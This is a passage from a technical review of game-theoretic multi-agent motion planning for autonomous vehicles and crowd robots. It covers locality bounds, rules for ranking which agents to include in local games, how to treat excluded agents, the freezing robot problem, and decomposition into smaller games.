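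Influence moves only one link per step, so by the time a distant change affects an agent's reward, discounting has made that reward less important. Each agent can therefore ignore everything more than k links away with little loss of accuracy. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) bounds the error by the largest possible total reward times γᵏ⁺¹, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, k must be at least 43 to bring this bound below 1% of the largest possible total reward.

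This kind of decay comes partly from the designer's decision to give the future less weight. A driving planner that weights every moment of a five-second plan equally lacks this source of decay. At ten steps per second, influence that moves one link per step can cross 50 links before the plan ends.

The guarantee is also weaker when agents respond to others further away, as when drivers watch the second car ahead. In *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026), an agent that responds to others up to two links away can spread influence three links per step. The guaranteed decay factor per link is then the cube root of γ, so the 43 links become about 130. If the graph branches quickly, this decay may be too slow, and the paper has to assume a faster rate.

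Without discounting, an agent's influence isn't guaranteed to fade with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that it does fade if interactions between agents are weak enough. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) refines this condition by including how sharply each agent reacts to changes in state. In the paper's example, a disturbance to agent 1 hardly reaches agent 2 if agent 1 hardly changes its action when its own state changes, even though agent 2's next state copies that action. By the same reasoning, a driver who smooths out small changes in speed disturbs the cars behind less than one who responds by braking sharply.

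Chakraborty and colleagues collect these effects in a matrix of influences between agents and require its largest eigenvalue to be below 1. This is less strict than earlier tests, which required the influences on each agent to add up to less than 1. Suppose agent 1 influences both itself and agent 2 with strength 0.6, and agent 2 influences only itself, also with strength 0.6. The influences on agent 2 add up to 1.2, which fails the earlier tests, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.6, which meets the new condition.

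The largest eigenvalue alone can be misleading for traffic. In a long line of cars with the same numbers, it is still 0.6, but the bound on long-run influence grows by half at each link, because 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. The theorem remains true because it includes a constant that can grow with the number of agents, so for a long line a planner would need to check that constant too.

### Many weak interactions or a few strong ones

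The number of agents that matter also depends on how the model spreads influence among them. Di, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, compare two ways of doing this. Their method finds an approximate equilibrium by minimising a single function. For N vehicles in d dimensions, the cost to one vehicle of being a distance z from another is

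$$N^{\beta-1}\,\rho\big(N^{\beta/d}\,|z|\big)$$

where ρ is now a function that falls with distance.

At β = 0, each vehicle interacts with all the others, but with a strength of only 1/N. As N grows, no single vehicle has much effect, and the planner can replace the others with their average distribution, as mean-field methods do. At β = 1, interactions have full strength, but their range shrinks in proportion to the typical spacing between vehicles. Each vehicle then interacts strongly with about the same number of neighbours, regardless of N.

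Di and colleagues use ρ(z) = 1/(z² + 1) on a road of length 2. With ten vehicles and β = 0, a vehicle at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.099 to the cost and one at a distance of 1 adds 0.05, so a vehicle ten times closer adds only about twice as much. With β = 1, the costs are 0.5 and 0.0099, a ratio of about 50, which gives a vehicle much more reason to avoid the one right next to it than β = 0 does.

In the simulations with β = 0, all ten vehicles followed nearly identical paths, while with β = 1 they spread out to give each other space, and some briefly reversed. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the β = 1 case to 30 vehicles, and the paths remained orderly. But the vehicles were points that all started in the same place and headed for the same target, and the penalty for overlapping was finite. The results therefore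 show that strong local costs make vehicles spread out, but not that they prevent collisions.

A local game fits the strong, short-range version much better. But the cost never reaches zero, so every pair of vehicles remains weakly linked, and the two theorems on sparse graphs don't strictly apply. To use them, the designer would have to set the cost to zero beyond some distance.

### How well traffic fits the assumptions

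Ordinary car-following comes closest to what the theorems require. While all drivers stay in their lanes, the links between cars don't change, and at normal gaps a smooth cost function describes drivers' preferences reasonably well.

In a merge, the links in the graph depend on the plans that the planner is solving the game to find. If B moves into the middle lane to make room, it gains a link to C and may lose its link to the ego vehicle. The planner could link every pair of cars that might conflict within the horizon, but on the flowing highway described earlier, this gives each car about nine neighbours and makes the conditions on θ harder to meet.

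Both theorems also imply that there is only one equilibrium. The merge has two equilibria, so it must violate the theorems' assumptions. The collision cost is highest when the ego vehicle and B are side by side and falls as either one moves ahead, which gives the ego vehicle one good position ahead of B and another behind. Cirant and Redaelli can relax the requirement that costs curve upwards, with guarantees that get worse as the horizon grows, but their relaxed version still doesn't allow two equilibria.

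The theorems are more plausible once the planner has decided who goes first, but that decision can still depend on a distant car. If going ahead of B and going behind B are almost equally good, a tiny influence from far away can change which one the planner chooses, and the plan then changes completely rather than slightly.

The assumption of bounded coupling is a problem at close range. With the inverse-square penalty described earlier, the coupling between two cars is 256 times as strong at 10 metres as at 40. So a bound that covers close encounters may be far too large for the theorem, even if the cars are far apart most of the time. Hu and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that levels off as the distance approaches zero, but it allows agents to overlap.

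Some planners, including ALGAMES, instead impose a hard minimum distance. In the line of cars, this is like making the weight p infinite once a gap reaches the minimum, so that r becomes 1. If the front car in a tightly packed queue stops one metre early, every car behind has to stop one metre early, however long the queue. When there is room to spare, the driver behind can let the gap shrink and stop where planned, so the change goes no further. A distant car's influence therefore depends on whether any car in between has room to spare, which can change within the few seconds a plan covers.

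## Rules for choosing which agents to include

On the flowing highway described earlier, about nine cars are within reach of the ego vehicle, but the solver may have time for a game with only three or four players. The planner therefore needs a rule for ranking the other cars. It must reapply the rule at every step, because the cars that matter change during a merge. The ranking must also take much less time than solving a larger game would.

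### Distance, lanes and crossing paths

The simplest rule includes every agent within a fixed distance and needs only their positions. *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (2025) chooses a distance that satisfies

$$d>2\,v_{\max}\,\Delta t$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the agents' top speed and Δt is the length of a planning step. Two agents heading straight for each other at top speed close the gap by $2v_{\max}\Delta t$ in one step, so nobody outside this distance can reach the ego vehicle before it plans again.

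This guarantee covers only one step. With a top speed of 35 m/s and a step of a tenth of a second, the minimum distance is 7 metres. A planner that used this distance would ignore a fast-approaching car 8 metres away, even though it would already be too late to brake. For a five-second plan, the formula gives 350 metres, which includes more than 50 cars on three lanes of flowing traffic. The designer has to choose a distance in between, and the best value varies from scene to scene. Qiu and colleagues used 1 metre in simulations with four agents and 1.5 metres with ten.

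The nearest-neighbour rule includes the k closest agents, however far away they are. This fixes the size of the game and makes the computing time more predictable. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores motion, so it can include a car 10 metres behind that is dropping back and leave out one 40 metres ahead that is braking hard.

On a highway, a map can help a planner choose which vehicles to include. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Efficient Self-evolving Algorithm for Decision-making and Control*, select the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest behind in each lane. They assume that other vehicles, which affect the ego vehicle only through these, have negligible influence. Their planner learns by trial and error and doesn't solve a game. It leaves out the selected vehicles behind too, because separate constraints stop the ego vehicle from cutting in front of them. In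 the merge example, that would exclude B, the one driver whose reaction decides whether the gap is long enough.

*Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for junctions that chooses which agents to include by whether their paths cross. The first level contains the agents whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, and the second contains those whose paths cross a first-level agent's. The planner includes as many complete levels as the solver has time for. In one of the paper's simulations, car 2 has priority over the ego vehicle but has to wait for car 3. A planner that plays a separate two-player game with each car yields to car 2. A planner that puts all three vehicles in one game predicts that car 2 will wait, so the ego vehicle goes.

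The planner also treats agents on parallel paths, such as pedestrians on a crossing, as a single player. It represents the group by the agent whose arrival time at the conflict point is closest to the ego vehicle's. At one busy junction, these steps reduce the game from 26 players to 4. If each player can go or yield, the number of combinations falls from 67 million to 16.

Liu, Wan and colleagues argue that the ego vehicle stays safe as long as the game includes the first level, since no agent outside that level has a path that crosses the ego vehicle's. This is only true if the planner knows every agent's path. A car that swerves around a cyclist may not be in the first level until it swerves. The first level can also be too large for the solver, and the method has no rule for choosing which agents to drop from it.

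### Scores that use motion

Chahine and colleagues propose several scores based on how agents are moving. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 35 m/s, with one car 15 metres away moving at the same speed and another stopped 60 metres ahead. The nearest-neighbour rule ranks the first car higher, even though its distance isn't changing and the ego vehicle will reach the stopped car in less than two seconds.

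One score measures how much an agent's contribution to the collision cost has risen since the last step:

$$\frac{\mu}{d_k^2}-\frac{\mu}{d_{k-1}^2}$$

Here $d_k$ is the current distance and μ is a constant. The score needs only two successive positions, and it ranks the stopped car first. But it rises so steeply at short range that slow, close agents can outrank fast, distant ones. If the near car were closing at 1 m/s, it would score about twice as much as the stopped car, even though it would take 15 seconds to arrive.

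The Jacobian score measures how much the ego vehicle's collision cost changes when another agent slightly changes its acceleration. The Hessian score is the norm introduced earlier, which reflects changes in the ego vehicle's best response. Computing either score requires a model of how the other agent moves and an estimate of its current steering and acceleration. For a brief change in acceleration, the Jacobian score falls with the cube of distance and the Hessian score with the fourth power. The near car's Jacobian score is therefore 64 times the stopped car's, and its Hessian score is 256 times as high. If all vehicles respond to their controls in the same way, both scores should rank agents much as distance does.

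The barrier-function score comes from a method that control engineers use to keep a system out of unsafe states. For a safety radius R, let

$$h=d^2-R^2,\qquad \text{score}=\dot h+\kappa h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of h and κ is a positive constant. A lower score means a higher priority, and a negative score means that the gap is closing faster than the safety condition allows. The inputs are positions and velocities. With R = 5 metres and κ = 1:

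- **Near car:** h = 15² − 25 = 200 and $\dot h$ = 0, so the score is 200.
- **Stopped car:** h = 60² − 25 = 3,575 and $\dot h$ = −2 × 60 × 35 = −4,200, so the score is −625.

A control barrier function also includes acceleration, using the score $\ddot h+2\kappa\dot h+\kappa^2h$. If the near car is directly ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², the score falls from 200 to −40 before the car's speed has changed. But the planner has to estimate other drivers' accelerations, which are harder to measure than their speeds.

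The table compares the scores, with μ set to one million and neither car accelerating. The sensitivity scores are relative to the stopped car.

| Rule | Car 15 m away, same speed | Stopped car 60 m ahead | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 15 m | 60 m | Near car |
| Rise in collision cost over 0.1 s | 0 | 30 | Stopped car |
| Jacobian | 64 | 1 | Near car |
| Hessian | 256 | 1 | Near car |
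| Barrier function | 200 | −625 | Stopped car |
| Control barrier function | 200 | −2,375 | Stopped car |

The barrier-function ranking depends heavily on κ. For an agent coming straight at the ego vehicle from well outside the safety radius, the score is negative when the agent is less than about 2/κ seconds away. This threshold is 2 seconds at κ = 1 and 0.4 seconds at κ = 5, the value Chahine and colleagues used in all their experiments. At κ = 5, the near car scores 1,000 and the stopped car 13,675, so the near car comes first. Below about κ = 1.24, the stopped car comes first.

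Even with a suitable κ, the score doesn't account for lanes. An oncoming car on the other side of a central barrier, 60 metres ahead, 10 metres to the side and travelling at 25 m/s, scores −3,525 and would displace both of the other cars. A planner could avoid this problem by using a map to remove cars that can't reach the ego vehicle, before calculating any scores. The score also doesn't always get lower as a collision gets closer. A stopped car 10 metres ahead scores −625, the same as one 60 metres ahead, while one 35 metres ahead scores −1,250.

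The most dangerous agent may not be the one whose reaction matters most, which complicates the choice of players. At 35 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 77 metres to stop even when it brakes at 8 m/s², so it has to steer around a stopped car less than 77 metres ahead. If that car has broken down, it can't react, and the planner could treat it as a fixed obstacle. If there is also a car nearby in the next lane, the outcome of the manoeuvre could depend on whether that car makes room.

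### Time to collision in pedestrian crowds

Studies of pedestrians also suggest that distance alone is a poor guide to who affects whom. In *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014) analysed the paths of 1,146 people outdoors and 354 people passing through bottlenecks in a laboratory. They compared how often pairs of people were at each distance with how often they would be if people ignored each other, which they estimated by pairing people who were never in the scene at the same time.

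If distance governed avoidance, the result would be the same at every speed of approach. In fact, people who were approaching each other quickly kept much further apart. When the researchers replaced distance with time to collision, τ, the differences between speeds disappeared. Here τ is how long two people could keep walking at their current velocities before they collided. The strength of avoidance fitted the formula

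$$E(\tau)=\frac{k}{\tau^2}\,e^{-\tau/\tau_0}$$

where k is a constant and τ₀ is about 3 seconds. A collision one second away therefore has 5.6 times the effect of one two seconds away. People who were not on course to collide showed no sign of avoiding each other beyond 0.4 metres.

People showed no detectable avoidance of collisions more than 2.4 seconds away outdoors, or more than 1.4 seconds away in the bottlenecks. Karamouzas and colleagues attributed the shorter range in the bottlenecks to screening by the people in between. They also warned that time to collision might not be enough to describe extremely dense crowds.

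In *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes*, Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2023) later found that this limit matters well before people are crushed together. They compared many kinds of crowd by how far others intrude on a person's space, added up over everyone within 2.4 metres, and by how soon the first collision would occur. Time to collision explained how people were arranged in sparse crowds with crossing paths, but distance explained it in a packed, waiting crowd.

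Simulations showed why personal space and time to collision are both necessary measures. When simulated people considered only personal space, they bumped into each other when two sparse streams crossed. When they considered only time to collision, they never spread out in a waiting area, because nobody was about to collide.

A barrier-function score combines distance and closing speed. The larger its parameter κ, the more weight distance gets relative to closing speed. The work by Cordes and colleagues suggests using a small κ for fast, open traffic and a larger one for a slow, dense crowd. It also suggests that a planner may need to include more agents in a dense crowd, because many people there intrude on someone's space at once, whereas the measure for sparse crowds uses only one person at a time.

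### Testing the rules in crowded simulations

Chahine and colleagues compared the rules in simulations where every agent starts on a grid and moves to a random position on it. In each run, all agents used the same rule and included the same number of other players in their local games, which ALGAMES solved. The researchers recorded the smallest distance between any two agents as a fraction of the radius at which the collision penalty begins, and averaged it over 20 runs.

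The smallest test had nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid, few enough to solve the full game offline for comparison. With three or more other players, the better local games kept the agents about as far apart as the full game did. Choosing players by either of the two barrier-function scores or by the rise in collision cost worked better than choosing the nearest ones, mainly when the game included only one or two other players.

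In one run with two other players, the nearest-neighbour rule included an agent that was passing harmlessly behind the ego agent and left out one on a collision course. It added the agent on the collision course one snapshot later, and the ego agent then had to make an evasive move. With the control barrier function, the ego agent ignored a nearby agent that was hardly moving and started planning around an approaching one earlier.

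Jacobian and Hessian ranking did worse than distance. Chahine and colleagues suggest this is because they measure an immediate response and don't account for how the paths develop. This weakens the case for using a small Hessian norm to justify a limit on neighbours, as Schwarting and colleagues did, but it doesn't rule out a Hessian calculated further along the plan. In the earlier example, the stopped car would be 7.5 metres away after 1.5 seconds, and its Hessian norm would then be 16 times that of the near car.

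With 25 agents on a 5 × 5 grid, the nearest-neighbour rule did poorly even as the number of players rose. When each agent played against only one other, ranking by the rise in collision cost let the closest pair come within 40% of the penalty radius on average. Ranking by the control barrier function kept that pair more than 60% of the radius apart. The simpler barrier function did about as well as the control barrier function when each agent played against at least two others.

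The last test used 27 simulated quadrotors on a 3 × 3 × 3 grid, and the results were more mixed than in the earlier tests. The simpler barrier function did worse than choosing by distance, especially in the smallest games. The control barrier function was clearly best with two or more other players, and it improved as the games grew. Acceleration may matter more here because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways.

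These results are fairly strong evidence against the nearest-neighbour rule in a crowd where agents approach from every side. The evidence for the control barrier function is weaker, because the researchers tuned κ for the barrier functions and the other rules had nothing to tune. They measured only the closest approach, so a rule that made agents slow or hesitant could still score well. Distance is a better guide on a highway, where traffic is much more orderly than in these grids.

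### Learning the choice from solved games

Qiu and colleagues train a neural network to choose the players instead of using a hand-written score. The network takes one second of every agent's past movement and gives every other agent j a number $m^{ij}$ between 0 and 1. One version uses positions and velocities, and another uses positions only. Neither version needs the other agents' costs or controls to select players, but the planner still needs every agent's full state to solve the resulting game.

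A yes-or-no choice would be hard to train, because small changes to the network would usually leave the selection unchanged. With ten agents, there are also 2⁹ = 512 possible selections. During training, the number therefore acts as a soft mask, which scales the shared cost between the ego agent and agent j:

$$\hat c^{\,i}=\sum_{j\neq i}m^{ij}\,c^{ij}$$

The solver finds an equilibrium of this softened game and also calculates how the solution would change if each $m^{ij}$ changed slightly. Training uses this information to reduce the loss

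$$L=\frac1N\sum_j m^{ij}(1-m^{ij})+\sigma_3\,\frac1N\sum_j m^{ij}+\sigma_4J^i$$

The first term is zero when every number is 0 or 1, so it pushes the network towards those values. The second penalises including more agents. The third is the ego agent's cost if it follows its plan from the softened game while the others follow their paths from the full game. Without this term, the network could minimise the loss by leaving everyone out. The constants σ₃ and σ₄ set the balance between the terms. To predict an agent's path, Qiu and colleagues replace the third term with the distance between the predicted and observed paths.

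Once trained, the network can include either every agent that scores above 0.5 or a fixed number of the highest scorers. The table shows the average minimum distance between the ego agent and any other agent in simulations with ten agents in a 7 × 7 metre area. The player counts include the ego agent.

| Rule | Players | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full game | 10 | 0.568 |
| Network, fixed number | 3 | 0.516 |
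| Network, score above 0.5 | 2.75 on average | 0.504 |
| Rise in collision cost | 3 | 0.485 |
| Jacobian | 3 | 0.482 |
| Hessian | 3 | 0.482 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.480 |
| Control barrier function | 3 | 0.480 |
| Barrier function | 3 | 0.479 |
| Closer than 1.5 m | 2.29 on average | 0.477 |

Under the cubic rule, a three-player game takes about 1/37 of the computation of a ten-player game. The network recovered about 40% of the distance lost by switching from the full game to nearest neighbours, but its advantage over nearest neighbours is only 0.035 metres, and the standard errors are as large as 0.042 metres. The evidence for the network is somewhat stronger than this comparison suggests, because it also led in simulations with four agents and kept a similar lead when it had to infer where the other agents were going. Its paths were slightly longer than those from nearest neighbours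 and turned more, as did the paths from the full game.

All the hand-written rules performed about equally well here, unlike in the 2023 tests. One possible reason is that Chahine and colleagues made every agent use the same limited game, whereas when only the ego agent leaves others out, the agents it ignores can still avoid it. The penalty for being close also has a different shape. Qiu and colleagues use $\exp(-d^2)$, which is steepest at about 0.7 metres and flattens at contact, so the Jacobian score can rank an agent 1 metre away above one 0.2 metres away.

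The differences in prediction were small. With ten agents, the best version of the network had an average error of 0.221 metres and nearest neighbours had 0.234, with standard errors of up to 0.016. On recordings of real pedestrians, every rule had an error between 0.493 and 0.499 metres. With the 0.5 threshold, the network selected an average of only 0.34 other people in these recordings, so at least two thirds of the time the game contained only the person whose path was being predicted. Because people in these recordings can be predicted this well on their own, the recordings are a weak test of rules for choosing neighbours.

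### Ranking agents on a self-driving car

Self-driving cars also have to choose between agents before planning begins, because detailed recognition and prediction models take too long to run on every agent. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system that Waymo tested on its cars. The car runs its most detailed models on the highest-ranked agents and simpler ones on the rest.

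To create training data, the team replayed recorded drives in simulation, with detailed models for every agent. They logged how much each agent forced the planner to change its path, and used this to sort agents into three grades of relevance. This let them label tens of millions of planning steps without asking people to judge which agents mattered.

The system uses a neural network to score agents from overhead images of the 80 × 80 metres around the car, which include past and predicted movement. A small set of decision trees combines these scores with features such as speed, type of road user and the time an agent needs to reach the car's path. The trees can rank thousands of agents in about half a millisecond. The neural network takes about 10 milliseconds, so it runs in parallel and the trees use its scores from the previous cycle.

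On about 11 million test steps, the system ranked one of the most relevant agents first 86.88% of the time. A hand-written rule, which mainly favoured agents that would overlap with the car's path soonest, did so 21.89% of the time. Much of the improvement came from training the system to compare agents. Decision trees using only hand-designed features scored 36% when trained to score each agent separately and 78% when trained to predict which of two agents mattered more. Adding the neural network raised this to 87%.

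In one example, the car is changing lanes, and another vehicle that is also changing lanes will cut in first. That vehicle matters more than the agent closest to the car's planned path. The system ranks it higher, but the nearest-neighbour rule could easily miss it.

The test measures agreement with Waymo's own planner, so if that planner wrongly ignores an agent, the ranking model learns to ignore it too. For other planners, Refaat and colleagues suggest planning once in an empty scene and once with a single agent added, then measuring how much the path changes. Like the definition in *Causal Agents*, this method could miss agents that matter only in combination.

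More recent work also ranks agents by their effect on the plan. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) applies the idea to agents the car can't see. It compares the paths a learned planner favours when given information about all agents with those it favours when given information about only the visible ones. It then scores each hidden agent by how much this difference shrinks when the planner is given information about that agent too. Other recent systems estimate the danger directly. *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) calculates the worst-case collision risk between each candidate path and each agent, while *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines an agent's current influence with its influence over the next three seconds.

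### A fixed number or a threshold

Once the planner has scored the agents, it can include a fixed number of them or every agent whose score passes a threshold. Qiu and colleagues prefer a threshold because a fixed number can make the planner include irrelevant agents on a quiet road and leave out important ones in a crowd. In their four-agent simulations, the threshold version of the network selected an average of 1.32 players, compared with 2 for the fixed-number version, and the minimum distance fell only from 0.817 to 0.797 metres.

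However, a threshold doesn't limit computing time. If many more agents suddenly pass it, the solver could miss its deadline, probably just when the scene has become more dangerous. A sensible compromise is to set a maximum number of agents as well, and to include only the highest-ranked ones when too many pass the threshold.

People don't seem to respond to a fixed number of neighbours. In *Is the neighborhood of interaction in human crowds metric, topological, or visual?* (Wirth, Dachner and colleagues, 2023), volunteers in virtual reality walked with a group of 12 virtual people, some of whom then turned by 10 degrees. Spreading the group out changed how the volunteers responded, which would not have happened if they had followed a fixed number of neighbours regardless of distance. The effect reversed when the researchers changed which neighbours were close, as a distance-based model predicted.

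A model in which people respond to everyone they can see fitted best. In the second experiment, its average error in walking direction was 1.18 degrees, compared with 1.48 for a model based on distance. Nearby people have more influence in this model because they move faster across the field of view and hide those behind them. The volunteers were following a group rather than avoiding collisions, so the result may not apply to traffic. But it suggests that a game with a fixed number of players will sometimes leave out people a pedestrian is responding to.

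The right maximum number of agents is also unclear. *SToRe3D* (2026) varied the number of detected agents supplied to a trained planning network and found that performance stopped improving at 10 to 20, far more than the three or four players in most local games. The planning network may use agents for context as well as interaction, as the forecasting models in *Causal Agents* seemed to do, so these agents don't all have to be players. Including 10 players instead of 4 in a game would take about 16 times as much computation.

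Whichever method the planner uses, two agents with similar scores can keep replacing each other. In the ten-agent simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the planner swapped a player about once a second when it ranked agents by the rise in collision cost, every 2.4 seconds when it chose the nearest neighbours, and every 3.3 seconds when it used the control barrier function. Each swap changes the game and can send the solver to a different equilibrium, so the ego vehicle might start to merge and then hesitate. A designer can reduce the swapping by replacing a current player only when a newcomer's score is better by a clear margin, but a large margin delays the response to a car that suddenly brakes.

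## Agents left out of the game, and splitting a scene into smaller games

After choosing its players, the planner still has to decide how to treat everyone else. Suppose the merge game includes the ego vehicle and B, but leaves out C, the car alongside B in the middle lane. There are three ways to treat C:

- **Delete it.** The solution may then have B making room by moving into the middle lane, where it would hit C.
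- **Keep it as a moving obstacle.** The planner forecasts C's path and both players avoid it. The plan makes no provision for C departing from the forecast.
- **Keep it in the state but fix its steering and acceleration.** The players still can't influence C, but the solution includes a rule for how they should adjust if C is ahead of or behind its expected position.

A small game from Rabbani and colleagues can be used to compare these treatments. Two robots start at position 0 and each makes one move. The ego robot wants to reach +1 and the other wants to reach −1. Both also pay for moving and for ending up more or less than 0.5 apart. If their moves are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the ego robot's cost is

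$$\tfrac12(v_1-1)^2+\tfrac12v_1^2+(v_1-v_2-0.5)^2$$

The other robot would move to −0.5 on its own, so the forecast is −0.5. Its best reply to the ego robot is $v_2=(v_1-1)/2$. The table shows what the ego robot does under each treatment and the resulting value of its cost function.

| Treatment of the other robot | Ego robot's move | Cost if the other robot replies | Cost if it follows the forecast |
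|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| Fixed forecast | 0.25 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| Player in the game | 0.33 | 0.306 | 0.389 |

If the other robot reacts, deleting it works slightly better than forecasting it, because the other robot does some of the adjusting. But deletion is much worse if the other robot doesn't react, so a fixed forecast is usually the safer choice. The third treatment also gives a move of 0.25, but the ego robot adds δ/2 to that move if the other robot is a distance δ from its expected position.

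The reply formula can also replace the other robot's optimisation, as in the racing planner by Rabbani and colleagues. The planner solves the ego robot's equation, $4v_1-2v_2=2$, together with the reply formula, and gets the same answer as the full game. Rabbani and colleagues proved that this works more generally for two players if the reply formula is exact. The planner has to hold $v_2$ fixed when it works out the ego robot's best move. If it substituted the formula into the ego robot's cost first, it would get 0.4, the leader's move in a leader-follower game.

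### Fixing an agent's input

In 2023, Vakil and Pierson, in *Selective Negotiations for Scaling Stochastic Dynamic Games*, introduced "asocial" agents, which stay in the state but follow fixed inputs. The matrix from the earlier merge example shows how this reduces the work. To make C asocial, the planner replaces C's row with one that allows no correction to its plan:

$$\begin{bmatrix}H_{EE}&H_{EB}&H_{EC}\\H_{BE}&H_{BB}&H_{BC}\\0&0&I\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\delta_E\\\delta_B\\\delta_C\end{bmatrix}=-\begin{bmatrix}g_E\\g_B\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

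The last row gives $\delta_C=0$. The blocks $H_{EC}$ and $H_{BC}$ then multiply zero, which leaves a system for the ego vehicle and B alone:

$$\begin{bmatrix}H_{EE}&H_{EB}\\H_{BE}&H_{BB}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\delta_E\\\delta_B\end{bmatrix}=-\begin{bmatrix}g_E\\g_B\end{bmatrix}$$

Under the cubic rule, solving this takes 8/27 of the work, or about 30%. The players still avoid C, because $g_E$ and $g_B$ include a penalty for getting close to it.

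Vakil and Pierson use this step in a solver that works backwards from the end of the plan. There, the right-hand side also includes terms for how far each agent is from its expected position. The players' rows keep their terms for C, and those terms give the rule for how the players adjust to C.

The overall saving is much smaller than 70%, because solving this system isn't the main cost. The planner also tracks how uncertain it is about every agent's state. With four cars and four state variables each, it needs 16 numbers for the expected state and 136 for the uncertainty, and fixing a car's input removes none of them. The work per iteration is proportional to

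$$N_{\text{players}}\,N^6$$

where N counts all agents. Fixing the inputs of two cars out of four halves the work, whereas deleting them would divide it by 128.

Over 50 trials of one game, choosing players selectively reduced computing time by 38%. The solver also needed 28% fewer iterations, which accounts for most of the saving. In a second test, an ego agent went through a narrow passage with three others, and the planner used the nearest-neighbour rule to choose its players. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

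| Other agents treated as players | Time per iteration (s) | Deviation from shortest path (m) | Time to goal (s) | Total acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.205 | 1.80 | 4.97 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 1.61 | 4.81 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 1.95 | 4.88 | 14.8 |

With one other player, the ego agent deviated 8% further from its path and accelerated more. Vakil and Pierson think the nearest-neighbour rule was too slow to add an important agent to the game. But the deviations varied so much between trials that the averages have standard errors of about 0.2 metres, so the test doesn't show a clear loss in performance. None of these measures includes collisions.

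One iteration took about as long as the 2026 racing planner needed for a complete eight-car plan, although that planner doesn't track uncertainty in this way. Treating some agents as asocial doesn't help much in a dense scene either, because doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by 64 even if the number of players stays the same.

### The freezing robot

Treating people as moving obstacles takes much less computation, but in a complex enough scene, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

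One apparent cause is uncertainty about where people will move. Suppose the planner's estimate of a pedestrian's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in each direction. After five seconds, the region that contains the pedestrian with 95% probability covers about 42 square metres. Even in a sparse crowd, with one person per 10 square metres, these regions overlap and leave no free floor.

Researchers therefore tried to forecast people more accurately, or limited how far the uncertainty could grow. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) agrees that this works in sparse crowds, but argues that a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts of each person, for example when a group of people walks shoulder to shoulder.

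Three people are walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each person is half a metre wide, with half a metre between them, and the robot needs a gap of 80 centimetres. If two neighbours each moved 15 centimetres apart, the robot could pass. People often make room for each other in this way, but a forecast that leaves out the robot won't include those steps. More accurate forecasts of this kind would only increase the probability the planner assigns to the way being blocked.

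Stopping or giving way can be unsafe. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit the wall while trying to make way for people.

Trautman's alternative forecasts the robot's and people's paths together, and gives low probability to combinations that come too close. It allows for people making room, though it isn't a game, because nobody minimises their own cost function. He tested it in a study of 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. The best version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, at densities close to one person per square metre. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to its surroundings was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

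These results are good evidence for modelling cooperation, because the people in the hall were real and could respond to the robot. But forecasting everyone together takes a lot of computation. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) reduces the computation by dividing the possible joint movements into collision-free regions. This only works if the planner keeps updating the regions.

A planner that uses a local game can still freeze if the people who need to make room are outside the game. In the corridor, the two people on either side of the gap have to be players, while the third can be an obstacle. Schwarting and colleagues could treat fifty cars as obstacles in their merge because one driver could open the gap.

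### One game for each group of cars

A planner can also divide the scene into several small games, so that every car is a player in one of them. *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning* (Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer, 2022) does this by drawing an arrow from each car to every car it observes, then finding the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which the arrows lead from any car to any other. The cars in each component play their own game, and the planner treats any car they observe outside the component as a moving obstacle.

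Consider five cars at a roundabout:

- Car 1 is about to enter, and car 2 is coming round towards it. They observe each other.
- Car 3 is in front of car 2. Car 2 observes car 3, but car 3 doesn't observe car 2.
- Car 4 is waiting at the next entrance. It and car 3 observe each other.
- Car 5 is behind car 1. It observes car 1, but car 1 doesn't observe it.

The components are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Cars 1 and 2 play a game with car 3 as an obstacle, cars 3 and 4 play a second game, and car 5 plans alone around a forecast of car 1. Under the cubic rule, one game with all five cars takes 125 units of work, while the three components take 8 + 8 + 1 = 17. Solving them in parallel takes only as long as solving the largest, which is 8 units of work. All the cars in a component also solve the same game, which avoids the problem of mismatched neighbour sets.

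The forecasts are a weak point because Jamgochian and colleagues assume that an outside car keeps its speed. If car 3 brakes to let car 4 in, the second game's solution includes the braking, but the forecast that cars 1 and 2 use does not. The planner could solve the second game first and use its solution as the forecast. Such an order always exists because arrows between components can't form a loop, but the planner could no longer solve all the games in parallel.

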